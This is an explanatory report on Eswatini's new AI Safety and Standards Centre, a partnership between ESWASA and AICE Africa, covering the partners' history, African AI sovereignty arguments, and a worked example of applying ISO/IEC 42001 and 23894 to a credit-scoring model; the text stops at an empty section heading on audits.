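# Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence

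## The launch in Mbabane and the two partners

The AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence is a joint programme of the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and AICE Africa. ESWASA is the national standards body of Eswatini, the southern African kingdom called Swaziland until 2018. AICE Africa is an AI training and development organisation in Nairobi, Kenya. The two launched the centre in Mbabane, Eswatini's capital, on 27 October 2026. They want it to build African capacity to assess, govern and certify artificial intelligence systems. They think the continent relies too much on outsiders for this work.

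Most of the public detail comes from one news report by Phidel Kizito of the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM, published two days after the launch. allAfrica brought it to a wider audience as *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The Kenyan newspaper The Standard also covered the launch. Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, puts more weight on business and consumers, writing that the centre should help African firms adopt AI responsibly and strengthen consumer protection.

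So far the partners have an agreement to work together and a list of tasks at very different stages, not the equipped building that the centre's name suggests.

| Part of the plan | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Partnership between ESWASA and AICE Africa | In place |
| EswasaOne, an AI platform for ESWASA's own information and workflows | In development |
| Training for standards officers, auditors, regulators and technical staff | Intended, no start date |
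| Research and testing laboratory | Proposed |
| Certification services | To be explored |
| AI Safety and Standards Summit in Mbabane | Planned for July 2027 |

The laboratory is the most ambitious item. Its staff would test AI systems against recognised international standards while taking account of African languages, datasets, infrastructure and social conditions. Certification is even further off. According to allAfrica, it depends on validated assessment methods, qualified personnel and suitable accreditation, and the partners have announced none of these for AI. They can start from ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk.

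The work is to begin inside ESWASA. "We are starting with our own internal transformation," said Ncamiso Mhlanga, ESWASA's executive director. Professional training, services to industry and regional cooperation are to follow. This order makes some sense, since people who have never run an AI system will probably struggle to audit someone else's. But automating ESWASA's own paperwork may not teach its staff much of what they need to test, say, a credit-scoring model whose supplier would rather keep it closed. The order also means that a ministry or bank in Eswatini cannot yet take a system to the centre to be checked. The summit is the only later step with a date, and because its purpose is cooperation between countries, it can be held before the centre has a working laboratory.

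ESWASA is to provide institutional leadership, knowledge of standards and national coordination. AICE Africa is to bring expertise in AI governance, build the technical parts, develop the programme and pass on its skills. At the start, AICE Africa, the Kenyan partner, has nearly all the AI knowledge, while ESWASA has nearly all the official standing, so the plan works only if AICE Africa does pass on its skills. The partners also expect universities and training institutions to support research and professional development, although Kizito names none.

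### Standards, tests, certificates and accreditation

Four terms from the world of standards run through the whole subject, and bottled water is an easy way into them.

A *standard* is an agreed document of requirements or guidance. A standard for bottled water might, among other things, limit the number of bacteria in a sample of a given size. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A laboratory can test the water by counting the bacteria in some bottles. Testing is one form of *conformity assessment*, which also includes inspecting the bottling plant and auditing its records. If the results are good, an independent body can provide *certification*, a written statement that the water meets the standard. *Accreditation* is confirmation by another body, after an examination, that the laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work.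 For example, a laboratory's accreditation for counting bacteria does not cover measuring lead.

Each of these depends on the others. If the standard is vague, the laboratory does not know what to count. If the laboratory is careless, the certifier will approve a wrong result in good faith. And if nobody has examined the certifier, a supermarket buyer in another country has little reason to believe the certificate, even if the water is good.

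Twenty-three small businesses in Ingelo, a local certification scheme in Eswatini, showed their products to the big supermarket chains in February 2026, according to UNDP's *Ingelo Certification Scheme Connects Eswatini MSMEs to Major Retailers* (2026). The products included bottled water, ice cream, chilli sauce and detergents. Sifiso Msibi, a buyer for the retailer Shoprite, said that the lack of certification had kept many local products out of formal shops. One reason products go uncertified is the price. UNDP's *Government Launches Local Certification Scheme* (2024) put the minimum cost of certifying a single product at up to E15,000, then about $818, because ESWASA had to use laboratories in neighbouring countries.

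The same UNDP article says Eswatini has no accredited laboratories for testing products, which seems too broad. The Southern African Development Community Accreditation Services (SADCAS) accredits laboratories and certifiers in several member states. Its list for Eswatini includes microbiology laboratories at the national water company and the municipal council of Manzini, as well as a test centre for electrical appliances. These facilities would be more useful to a water bottler than to a maker of floor polish. The general problem is still real, because a country can have a standards body and a set of standards but still have to send its samples abroad.

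Certificates also differ in what they cover, which may be the water itself, the way the bottler runs the plant, or the skills of a person who works there. ISO 9001, the best-known international standard for quality management, covers how the plant is run, but a well-run plant can still produce a bad batch. ESWASA's own accreditation is for certifying firms to ISO 9001, according to SADCAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025).

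### ESWASA

The *Standards and Quality Act, 2003*, published in the Swaziland Government Gazette, created ESWASA as the Swaziland Standards Authority, which is why older sources call it SWASA. Some later documents call the law the Quality and Standards Act. ESWASA is a body corporate, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It is also a public enterprise that answers to the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Trade.

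Parliament gave ESWASA a wide set of functions. It writes standards, arranges tests of local and imported goods, controls the use of certification marks, runs educational work and charges fees for its services. It may also assess other organisations' quality systems and accredit laboratories and quality practitioners, although SADCAS accredits ESWASA's own certification service. The minister can make a standard mandatory on the recommendation of ESWASA's council, after at least two months' public notice and a chance for objections. Nobody may then sell a product that doesn't meet the standard.

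The drafters are unlikely to have considered whether these powers would extend to AI. They wrote mostly about "commodities", and their examples are food and drugs. However, their definition of a commodity includes a "system", and one of ESWASA's functions is to promote standards in commerce and the public sector generally. Training people and publishing guidance on AI seem well within its powers. A mandatory standard for AI software would be a bolder use of them, and the partners have not proposed one.

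The council that governs ESWASA has close ties to government. Its chair must be a public officer, and up to four other seats go to public officers, one of them from the Ministry of Finance. Organised industry and commerce get up to three seats. The director is also a member and acts as secretary. This adds up to at most nine members. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Eswatini Country Commercial Guide* gives the total as ten, which may include a co-opted adviser, who has no vote. The minister appoints the members to three-year terms, appoints the director, and can give the council binding directions. No seat is reserved for consumers, universities or anyone with a technical background in computing, though the council can co-opt advisers.

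Certification also carries little legal risk for ESWASA. Under section 22 of the Act, nobody can bring a claim against the authority or its staff on the ground that a product meets a standard or carries a certification mark. Someone harmed by a product with a valid mark would have to claim against the manufacturer. If the centre certifies AI systems under the same law, this rule would presumably apply to them too.

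ESWASA's output is modest compared with that of standards bodies in larger countries. The U.S. Commerce Department credits it with work on close to 300 standards, in a text that seems to date from about 2023. Where no local standard exists, ESWASA helps companies find one from a neighbouring country, and local companies use South African standards most. Small firms know little about standards or how they might benefit from them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the body behind ISO 9001 and one of the two behind the AI standards. Its membership list shows that Eswatini was a correspondent member in May 2025, a grade below full membership.

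ESWASA ordinarily works on physical goods and exports. In April 2026 it planned a morning seminar for local firms on reaching export markets, according to News on Africa's *Eswatini Standards Authority to Host Standards Seminar 2026*. News on Africa's *Lubombo Women's Cooperative Earns SWASA Certification for Organic Products* reports that ESWASA also awarded a product certificate to a women's cooperative in the Lubombo region, after which the cooperative could sell its organic products in local markets.

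ESWASA has, however, done something similar before. Companies in Eswatini that wanted an ISO 9001 certificate used to need a certifier from abroad. Tsabedze's *SWASA to issue ISO 9001 standard certification* reported the commerce minister's announcement that ESWASA could now certify them itself and that this would save them money. The partners now make the same argument about AI, and ESWASA did become accredited for ISO 9001. But auditors around the world had been doing ISO 9001 audits for decades, so ESWASA could learn from courses, textbooks and colleagues in other countries, whereas an AI testing laboratory has much less to learn from.

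Mhlanga, who leads ESWASA, came from the water sector. Mdluli, in *Ncamiso Mhlanga is new ESWASA director*, reports that Mhlanga holds a master's degree in water resources management from the University of Dar es Salaam and a bachelor's in agriculture from the University of Eswatini, and that he spent the previous seven years as country director of the charity WaterAid. Manqoba Khumalo, the commerce minister who introduced him to the staff, praised his fundraising record and credited him with raising more than E200 million for projects across the country. Mdluli mentions no earlier work on AI or standards. That is not unusual for the head of a public body, and Mhlanga's ability to raise money may be what the centre needs most, but the centre will have to rely more on AICE Africa as a result.

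### AICE Africa

AICE stands for AI Centre of Excellence, and sources disagree on when it began. *Kenya's AICE to train 1000 AI engineers in 3 years*, a magazine article from early 2021, dates it to September 2020 and lists the data scientist Claire Matuka as a co-founder with John Kamara, Carol Muchemi and Natasha Ochiel. Milken Institute's *John Kamara*, a biography for a 2026 conference, calls Kamara founder and chief executive "since 2019". The safer year is 2020, because the article appeared within months of the founding and is based on an interview with a co-founder, while speakers normally supply their own conference biographies. Kamara may well have been working on the idea before then. Sources also disagree on how many founders there were. The Star's *Kenya can be Wakanda! AI guru gives three tips* (2023) calls Kamara a co-founder, but the organisation's team page, VC4A's *AI Centre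 OF Excellence*, lists him as the only founder, with Matuka as head of AI and Ochiel as head of business.

In its first months AICE depended on funding from Ada Labs Africa, a Nairobi startup incubator whose chief executive was Kamara. AICE supplied AI services to other startups in the incubator, including the health-records company Afya Rekod, so it has been an AI developer as well as a school from early on.

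Training was the main ambition. Early in 2021 AICE aimed to train 1,000 AI engineers within three years, and had a first class of 30 on a four-month course. In June 2021 it announced a larger scheme with Ada Labs and the American chipmaker NVIDIA (HapaKenya, *Ada Labs partners with AICE, NVIDIA to launch initiative*, 2021). Bizcommunity's *Ada Labs, AICE partner with Nvidia to develop AI skills in Africa* reported that the scheme aimed to train more than 4,000 engineers in five African cities, again within three years, and that a first cohort of 40 was already at work in Nairobi. The three companies also spoke of applied research and open-source tools.

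Reaching 1,000 to 4,000 people in three years would have required far larger courses than the one AICE started with, which had 30 or 40 people in one city. Three years allow nine consecutive four-month courses, so AICE would have had to teach about 110 people at a time to reach 1,000, and about 440, or nearly 90 in each of the five cities, to reach 4,000.

Both deadlines passed in 2024, but none of these accounts includes the number of people who finished. When The Star interviewed Kamara in April 2023, two years in, he talked at length about the shortage of skilled people and about a bootcamp he runs for 11-year-olds, but gave no total for the engineers. The 2026 biography credits him with "one of the largest AI talent structures in the continent", also without a number. AICE may have trained a great many people, but anyone judging from its record whether it can train Eswatini's standards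 officers and auditors has only the targets and the first classes to go on.

AICE Africa's 2021 course aimed to turn programmers and data scientists into AI engineers, and covered Python programming, data cleaning, machine learning algorithms and neural networks. An auditor needs some of that, but also needs to know how to gather evidence in somebody else's organisation, decide whether it meets a given clause, and write up findings the client will dislike. AICE Africa has no published record of teaching these auditing skills before.

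Kamara grew up in Ireland and moved to Africa around 2017, where he worked as Africa chief executive for Cortex Logic, an AI company in Cape Town. Arguing for training in The Star, he used India as his example. He said that India, like Africa, missed the industrial revolution, but it invested in people for twenty years and built a service industry on their skills. African countries, he argued, neither invest in human skills nor understand their value. He wanted Kenya to become known as the place where the world finds its data scientists. He mentioned governance only briefly, saying he hoped governments would start thinking about AI policies and committees. With the centre in Mbabane, he moves from training engineers to examining their work.

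The 2026 biography also lists him as chief AI futurist at Equity Group Holdings, a Kenyan banking group; founder of Adanian Labs, a venture studio that he says has supported more than 60 startups in five countries; and the person behind AfyaRekod. An earlier version, also from the Milken Institute, includes a board seat at the Machine Intelligence Institute of Africa. These connections could bring the centre its first clients, but they could also create conflicts of interest, since the centre wants to assess AI used by organisations such as banks and health platforms.

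### Budget, staff and legal form

Kizito's report for Capital FM does not include the centre's budget, funder or number of staff, or whether anybody works there full time. The centre's legal form is also unclear. It could be a department of ESWASA, a new company, or a name for a contract between the two partners. The report does not cover how ESWASA chose AICE Africa or which partner, if either, pays the other. The partners may have settled all of this without telling the press.

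Under the Act of 2003, ESWASA can accept money from its own government, other governments, private persons and international organisations, so a donor or a company could lawfully pay for the centre. It can borrow only if the commerce minister approves and the finance minister agrees. Section 8 lets the council use outside bodies, including foreign ones, to perform ESWASA's functions, but only with the minister's approval and for a specific period. If AICE Africa is to carry out tests or audits in ESWASA's name, rather than just advise and train, section 8 would seem to apply, and there ought to be an approval with an end date.

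Some of the money should eventually become public. ESWASA must send the minister audited accounts and an annual report, which the minister lays before Parliament and the council then publishes. Its financial year normally ends on 31 March, so the report for the year to March 2027 would be the first to cover the launch. The law requires a balance sheet and a statement of income and expenditure for the authority as a whole, but not a separate line for each programme. The accounts could therefore omit a figure for the centre unless the minister requests one.

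## The case that Africa should assess the AI it uses

The two partners give different reasons for wanting the centre. Ncamiso Mhlanga of ESWASA said that once businesses and public services run on AI, "standards bodies must be able to assess it". John Kamara of AICE Africa talks about AI sovereignty, a loose term for a country's or region's ability to build, run, evaluate or govern the AI it depends on. allAfrica reports that he thinks sovereignty requires institutions that can "evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on".

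These were short remarks for a news story. Filled out, the argument behind them seems to be:

1. African institutions increasingly use AI that companies elsewhere have built.
2. The people who test these systems abroad do not design their tests for African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions.
3. An institution that cannot assess a system cannot bargain over it, refuse it or get it corrected.
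4. So Africans should build the capacity to assess AI, and build it in Africa.

Suppose the health ministry in Mbabane wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions in siSwati, Eswatini's main language. The supplier is American and has good test results, nearly all in English. Officials suspect that the chatbot gives worse answers in siSwati and recommends medicines local clinics don't stock, but they can't show it. Without knowing how or how often it fails, they can't ask for a discount, give the minister more than a hunch for turning it down, or tell the supplier what to fix if they buy it. A small team that could write siSwati questions and mark the answers would give them that evidence.

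### Facts and values in the argument

African institutions use AI from abroad, and hardly anyone disputes this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, helped to organise a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 for officials from 12 African countries. Its subsequent case study, *AI governance in Africa*, describes AI as largely a foreign product. How much of it African governments use is less certain. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) describes public-sector use in Africa as at an early stage, while researchers had already listed 686 AI programmes in the European Union's public sector. Business use may be wide but shallow. *Don't fall for AI FOMO* (Hinchcliffe, 2025) includes an interview with Kamara, who had run workshops for more than 200 senior executives and struggled to get them past "we're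 using ChatGPT".

The claim about foreign tests is also factual, but most of the usual evidence for it is about the systems, not the tests. The African Union's drafters expected AI from other regions to fit African culture and infrastructure badly. The OECD found that African languages make up too little of the training data behind most commercial systems, which makes those systems less accurate and reliable in African settings. These are good reasons to expect faults, but they don't show that a foreign tester would miss them, which is a separate question with its own evidence. A laboratory in London could hire siSwati speakers, although it may never do so because it would have so few customers in Eswatini.

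Local conditions also vary within Africa, which is a problem for a centre that aims to serve the whole continent. A chatbot that works in siSwati may fail in Hausa, and a testing team in Mbabane probably has fewer Hausa speakers to call on than one in London. *Harnessing AI responsibly*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls for local and marginalised communities to take part in risk assessment, which demands more than locating a laboratory in Africa.

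The causal claim about bargaining is too strong as it stands. A ministry can refuse a system without testing it, borrow another regulator's findings, or write a contract under which the supplier pays for failures. But without any assessment of its own, it can't do these things for good reasons. Assessment is also not enough by itself. Sidney (2026), a lawyer, argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that African countries mostly have decent rules but lack the leverage to make suppliers follow them. The capacity to audit is one source of leverage on Sidney's list, along with access to a market, the volume of public purchasing, control over infrastructure and data, and penalties. Eswatini, with little more than a million people, has almost no market power. A large supplier that gets a bad report there might fix the fault, or it might just sell elsewhere.

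The conclusion that the capacity should be in Africa rests partly on a value judgement. If the London laboratory hired the siSwati speakers and tested the chatbot well and cheaply, someone who cared only about accurate results would be satisfied, but Kamara probably would not. "But is it by us?" he asked of the AI now arriving in Africa, in ITWeb Africa's *Africa needs to create its own AI path*. Kponyo, Fosu and colleagues, in *AI Sovereignty in Africa*, similarly want Africans to form their own idea of what AI should be, one that "emerges from within". People can reasonably hold this value for its own sake. A finance minister may find it easier to accept the practical argument that the London laboratory could raise its prices, lose interest, or decide for itself which faults matter.

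### Kamara's path for Africa

Evaluation is a fairly new theme for Kamara. In 2023 he told The Star that Africa would keep going back and forth if it had assets but lacked skills. In the two ITWeb interviews, his main worry was jobs. He said Africa should stop following the path the West had mapped out and first decide what it wanted from AI. He wanted schools and universities to use AI to spread knowledge, and large companies to buy from young African developers instead of competing with them. He also suggested retraining customer service workers who lose their jobs to AI so they could produce the African data that AI systems lack.

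He wanted Africans to build AI as well. He told Hinchcliffe that telephone companies, which already reach farmers and informal traders, should do more than partner with the big American cloud firms, and he asked where the African platform was for young developers to build models on. Neither write-up mentions testing or standards. The centre in Mbabane therefore adds to a broader programme, and Kamara sees evaluation as only part of the sovereignty Africa needs.

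### The African Union's plan

Kamara and Mhlanga can cite the African Union's AI strategy in support of their case. The union, which has 55 member states, adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024 for 2025 to 2030. One of the strategy's eight guiding principles, "Local First", covers the assessment of AI as well as its development and use.

The eleventh of the plan's fifteen action areas is the adoption of technical standards for safe and secure AI across the continent, but none of the actions listed under safety and security is to write or adopt a standard. They include an expert group on peace and security, an annual conference, and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. The centre would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. The drafters seem to have had disinformation and cyberattacks in mind more than faulty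 chatbots, so the laboratory proposed for Mbabane, which would test individual systems, would do rather different work. Kizito's report of the Mbabane launch does not mention the African Union.

The passages on evaluation are much closer to Kamara's argument. The African Union wants tools for assessing AI, and independent reviews that can include consultation with the people a system affects. It also wants member states to have independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards "as they emerge" and offer redress to people who suffer harm. Governments would keep public registers of the AI systems they use, with a record of incidents and instructions for making complaints. A regional ethics board would review plans for large new systems. The drafters admitted that the African Union's own staff needed training before they could carry out the strategy.

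The timetable scheduled little of this for completion by late 2026. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for national strategies, governance frameworks, fundraising, an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start only in 2028. National strategies are the easiest part to count. Six countries had one in 2024, and the OECD's list from April 2026 has 17, if Lesotho counts, which the OECD also lists among the countries still working on theirs. That is progress, but more than two thirds of the member states are not on the list. The OECD's case study doesn't mention the advisory board or the safety centre, but it is mainly about national policy, so this is weak evidence that they don't exist.

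Eswatini is not on the OECD's list. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) put it among about 34 countries that had released no AI policy or roadmap. ESWASA is thus preparing to assess AI before the government has published a view on what AI is for or which risks it will accept. This may not matter for training, but it will when an assessor must decide whether a fault is serious enough to fail a system.

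Africa also has few people who can assess AI. The OECD found that many African countries have regulators with relevant powers but limited technical ability to judge the risks of AI. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* identifies weak institutions as the main obstacle to responsible AI in Africa and notes a shortage of specialists. This shortage supports the case for a centre that trains assessors, but it will also make it hard for such a centre to hire them.

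*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) is more critical of the whole effort. It studies 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, and concludes that the African Union uses policy to assert an African approach to AI "before the material conditions exist to sustain it". The centre in Mbabane, whose laboratory is still only planned, fits that description quite well. Turobov sees a purpose in this, because an ambitious document can help to mobilise institutions. But such a document is of little use unless funding and staff eventually follow.

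### Data, computing, models and evaluation

African officials and writers often use the word "sovereignty" for quite different things, with very different prices.

The debate over digital sovereignty in Africa has often centred on where data is kept and who has authority over it, as Whitehead observes in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* (2026). Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital policy, says in African Business' *Data is the new oil* (2025) that "African data must stay in Africa". Chief Fortune Charumbira, president of the Pan-African Parliament, has called for control over health and humanitarian data in particular, and over the AI that developers build on it. The Nigerian cyber security expert Professor Ademola thinks location is too narrow a test. In Ghana News Agency's *Nigerian cyber security expert highlights Africa’s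 AI shortfall* (2026), he calls sovereignty "ultimately a question of power" and asks who extracts the value. Control over data is worth having, but it does not establish whether a system works, since a ministry could keep every patient record on a server in Mbabane and still run a bad diagnostic model on them.

"Africa cannot rely on borrowed infrastructure to lead in AI," wrote Tshilidzi Marwala, the South African rector of the United Nations University, in *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* (2025). Heads of state seem to agree. Ndege (2026), in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*, describes AI as taking centre stage when they met in Nairobi in May 2026. Computing infrastructure is expensive. The "Africa AI Factory" of Cassava Technologies and the chipmaker NVIDIA is a $720 million investment, according to African Business' *From strategy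 to sovereignty* (2025). Even a data centre in Africa can leave control outside the continent. Senegal's government used its Diamniadio data centre to claim sovereignty, but Global Policy's *Re-imagining Africa’s sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world* argues that the project strengthened China's economic interests there. The OECD now lists the data centre among Senegal's AI initiatives.

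Some governments want their own models. Egypt has built Karnak, an Arabic language model that its public services use, and Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD reports that Nigeria accepts that training a frontier model often costs too much to be worth it. In *'Not Even a Producer of Data'* (Whitehead, 2026), the researcher Yves Kokou goes further than most and urges African countries not to settle for consuming AI, using other people's solutions, or even producing data.

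Evaluation is probably the cheapest of the four to acquire. An evaluator does not have to train a model or own a data centre, and can often question a chatbot through the same interface as any paying customer. In the siSwati example, a team might write 1,000 health questions and ask two nurses to each mark every answer. At three minutes an answer, the marking would take each nurse 50 hours. The team could reuse the questions on the next version and on a competitor's product. African researchers already build tests like this. Since 2018, members of Masakhane, a grassroots network of African researchers that has had British support, have developed open benchmarks (shared sets of test questions or tasks) for more than 100 African languages.

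This is an inference, since ESWASA and AICE Africa have not published a price for their laboratory. It also applies best to chatbots, where a tester can see and judge each answer. To check a system that picks out suspicious tax returns, the tester would need real tax records, the later outcome of each case, and probably the supplier's help. Testing must also be paid for repeatedly, because suppliers update their models and old test questions leak into training data. Still, a country that could not afford an AI factory could pay for a few good testers.

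### Dependence on foreign standards and models

A sceptic could answer that the centre would still leave Africa dependent. It plans to start from ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which international committees wrote, and Eswatini is not a full member of ISO. Most of the models it tested would be foreign, and EswasaOne, the AI platform for ESWASA's own work, may well run on a foreign model too. A supplier could also change its product the week after a test. Ademola warned that Africa could become a spectator while others set the standards, and a centre that audits against those standards might bring Africa closer to the process without giving it a role in setting them.

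Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology group, describes a "Brussels Effect" on African data laws, meaning the influence of European Union rules on countries outside the bloc. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, objects to accounts in which the rest of the world merely receives European rules, American platforms and Chinese infrastructure. She sees the African Union's strategy as a way to coordinate positions before international negotiations end, but accepts that a few powers still control much of the infrastructure and the agenda.

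The best reply is that a country can assess technology it does not own. ESWASA's founding law already lets it arrange tests of imported goods, and Eswatini does not need to own a paint factory to check imported paint for lead. The tester needs a sample, a sound method and a buyer or regulator who will act on the result. It can use a foreign method without having to accept the manufacturer's figures. The Mbabane laboratory is also supposed to take account of local languages and conditions when it applies international standards, and most of its independence would come from doing so.

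This reply seems right, but it supports only part of Kamara's claim. He wants institutions that can evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on, and a laboratory only lets them evaluate. Governing a system requires the power to ban it, fine the supplier or refuse to pay. Improving it requires the ability to change the model or persuade its owner to. If a laboratory finds that the siSwati chatbot fails a fifth of its questions, the health ministry will still have to ask the supplier to fix it.

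## The case for management standards, and how they work

The centre wants to start from two standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. Both cover who is responsible for an AI system within the organisation that builds or uses it, how staff look for risks, and what they do when they find one. Neither is a method for testing the system itself. An organisation can be certified as meeting the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, but not for following the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894.

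The hope is that a well-run organisation will find most faults itself, and will keep finding them after the supplier changes the product. Suppose a small lender in the city of Manzini buys a credit-scoring model from a foreign software company and turns down every applicant who scores below a cut-off. Among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects 4% of those from urban areas and 8% of those from rural areas, and at first nobody at the lender knows this.

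### The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text, which India adopted without changes. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice.

Clause 4 covers context and scope. The lender must identify its role, as a customer rather than a developer, and the laws, contracts and people that bear on its use of AI. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, which it probably is for a company that lends to maize farmers. The lender then writes down which parts of the business the AI management system covers, in this case "AI used in decisions on personal loans".

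Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources, and make someone responsible for reporting back on how the system performs.

Clause 6, planning, involves most of the hard thinking. The lender sets criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, designs a way of assessing risks that gives comparable results each time, decides how to treat the risks it finds, and sets objectives that are measurable "if practicable". Clause 7, support, covers skills, communication and documents. The lender needs evidence that whoever checks the model is competent, which in a small firm may mean training a loan officer who has never calculated an error rate.

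Under clause 8, operation, the lender carries out the plans. It must repeat its risk assessment at set intervals and whenever it expects a significant change, and it must control products from outside, including the model. Clause 9, evaluation, requires monitoring, impartial internal audits, and a regular review by top management. Under clause 10, improvement, if the lender finds that it has broken a requirement, it must correct the problem, look for the cause, and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

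Clause 6 also requires an *AI system impact assessment*. It covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse, whereas an ordinary business risk assessment might consider only the lender's own losses. It must take account of the place where the lender uses the system, so a supplier's test on salaried borrowers in another country would be poor evidence on its own.

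The standard's guidance gives access to loans as an example of a social effect, and names children, elderly people, workers and people with impairments as groups that may need protection. Rural people are not on that list, so the lender has to think of them itself. In this case, a loan officer points out that farmers receive most of their money after the harvest, and that the model may treat irregular income as a warning sign. The lender records this as a possible harm, though it doesn't yet know how often it happens.

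### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

A *control* is any measure that changes a risk, such as a rule or a second signature. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | One control, as the lender might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy every year |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
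| Resources | 5 | List the data, tools and people behind the model |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Keep the results for five years |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs while the model is in use |
| Data | 5 | Set quality requirements for applicants' data |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let applicants report unfair rejections |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use the model only for its intended type of loan |
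| Third parties and customers | 3 | Agree with the supplier who fixes which faults |

An organisation first decides which controls its risks call for, then compares them with the list of 38 to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. It doesn't have to use all 38, and it may add its own. It records the result in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each control.

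The lender includes the control on suppliers because it bought the model, and leaves out the control on processes for designing and developing AI because it develops none. Both decisions are easy to defend. If it also left out the control on data quality, arguing that the supplier had trained the model, an auditor should object. That control covers the data used to run a system as well as the data used to build it, and the lender's clerks enter the applicants' incomes.

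Annex B has advice on how to carry out each control, including much of the standard's most concrete material. It recommends, for example, that test data represent the people on whom the organisation will use the system, and that the evaluation plan include acceptable error rates. An organisation must consider this advice but needn't follow it, or explain in its statement which parts it didn't follow. Even the control on verification and validation only requires the organisation to define and document its measures and the criteria for using them. Evaluating the system against those criteria is a recommendation, worded as "should". The standard doesn't specify the test, though an auditor would probably still object if the lender wrote a test plan and never ran it, since clause 9 requires evidence of monitoring.

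### The risk cycle in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) adds guidance on AI to ISO 31000, an older guide to managing risks of any kind. It follows ISO 31000's numbering and often just refers back to it, so a reader needs both. For three of the eight general principles of risk management, it adds nothing about AI. It mainly gives the lender an order of work: set the context, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them, and keep monitoring.

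*Setting the context.* ISO/IEC (2024), the European edition of the same guidance, recommends an inventory of all the AI in the organisation. The lender finds the credit model and a debt-collection tool that one team bought without telling anybody. It then sets its criteria before seeing any results. It will accept a wrongful rejection rate of up to 6% in any group of applicants, provided no group's rate is more than 1.5 times another's.

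*Identify.* According to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, organisations find risks by going through their objectives for AI and the possible sources of trouble. One of the lender's objectives is fairness, and a likely source of trouble is the data the supplier used to train the model. With these and the loan officer's remark about harvests in mind, the lender can examine the specific risk that the model turns away rural people who would repay.

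*Analyse.* The lender now has to find out how often this happens. Rejected applicants get no loan, so the lender can't see whether they would have repaid one. For three months, therefore, it records the model's scores but ignores them and gives every applicant a small loan. Of the 600 urban and 600 rural applicants, 500 in each group repay. The model would have rejected 20 of the urban repayers (4%) and 40 of the rural ones (8%).

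A smaller trial would have been cheaper but much less informative. With 100 repayers in each group, the same percentages would mean 4 people and 8 people. Even if the model were equally accurate for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about three out of ten trials. With 500 in each group, this would happen in less than one out of 100 trials.

*Evaluate.* The rural rate is over the 6% limit and twice the urban rate, so it fails both of the lender's criteria. If the lender had looked only at the average for all repayers, which is exactly 6%, it might have stopped there. ISO/IEC also suggests comparing a new system with the one it replaces. If loan officers used to turn down 12% of creditworthy rural applicants, the model would be an improvement, so switching it off would do harm.

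To *treat* the risk, the lender can choose from four responses listed in the AI framework of NIST, the American government's standards institute: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. It could avoid the risk by no longer using the model for rural applicants. It could transfer some of the risk through a contract that makes the supplier pay for errors, but this wouldn't get the farmer a loan. Accepting the risk as it stands would break the lender's own criteria. So the lender decides to mitigate the risk by having a loan officer review every rural rejection and asking the supplier to correct the model.

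The lender tests the review on the 100 rural applicants from the trial whom the model would have rejected. Forty of them repaid and 60 did not, but the officers don't know which. They approve 24 people, of whom 18 had repaid and 6 had not. That leaves 22 wrongful rejections among 500 creditworthy rural applicants, or 4.4%, which meets both criteria. The review requires some extra work and adds one bad loan for every three good ones.

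The lender then monitors the system, because the officers may get careless, the supplier may update the model, or a drought may change who can repay. It plans a smaller check every year and another whenever a new version of the model arrives, and it keeps a record.

| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model rejects rural applicants who would repay |
| Suspected cause | Irregular income lowers the score |
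| Finding | Wrongful rejections: 8% rural, 4% urban |
| Limits | 6% for any group; no group above 1.5 times another |
| Treatment | Officer reviews every rural rejection; lender asks supplier for a correction |
| Result | Wrongful rejections: 4.4% rural |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | Head of lending |
| Next check | In 12 months, or with the next version of the model |

The head of lending signed because ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. In this case, the head of lending has decided it is tolerable that twenty-two creditworthy people would still go without a loan.

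### The audits

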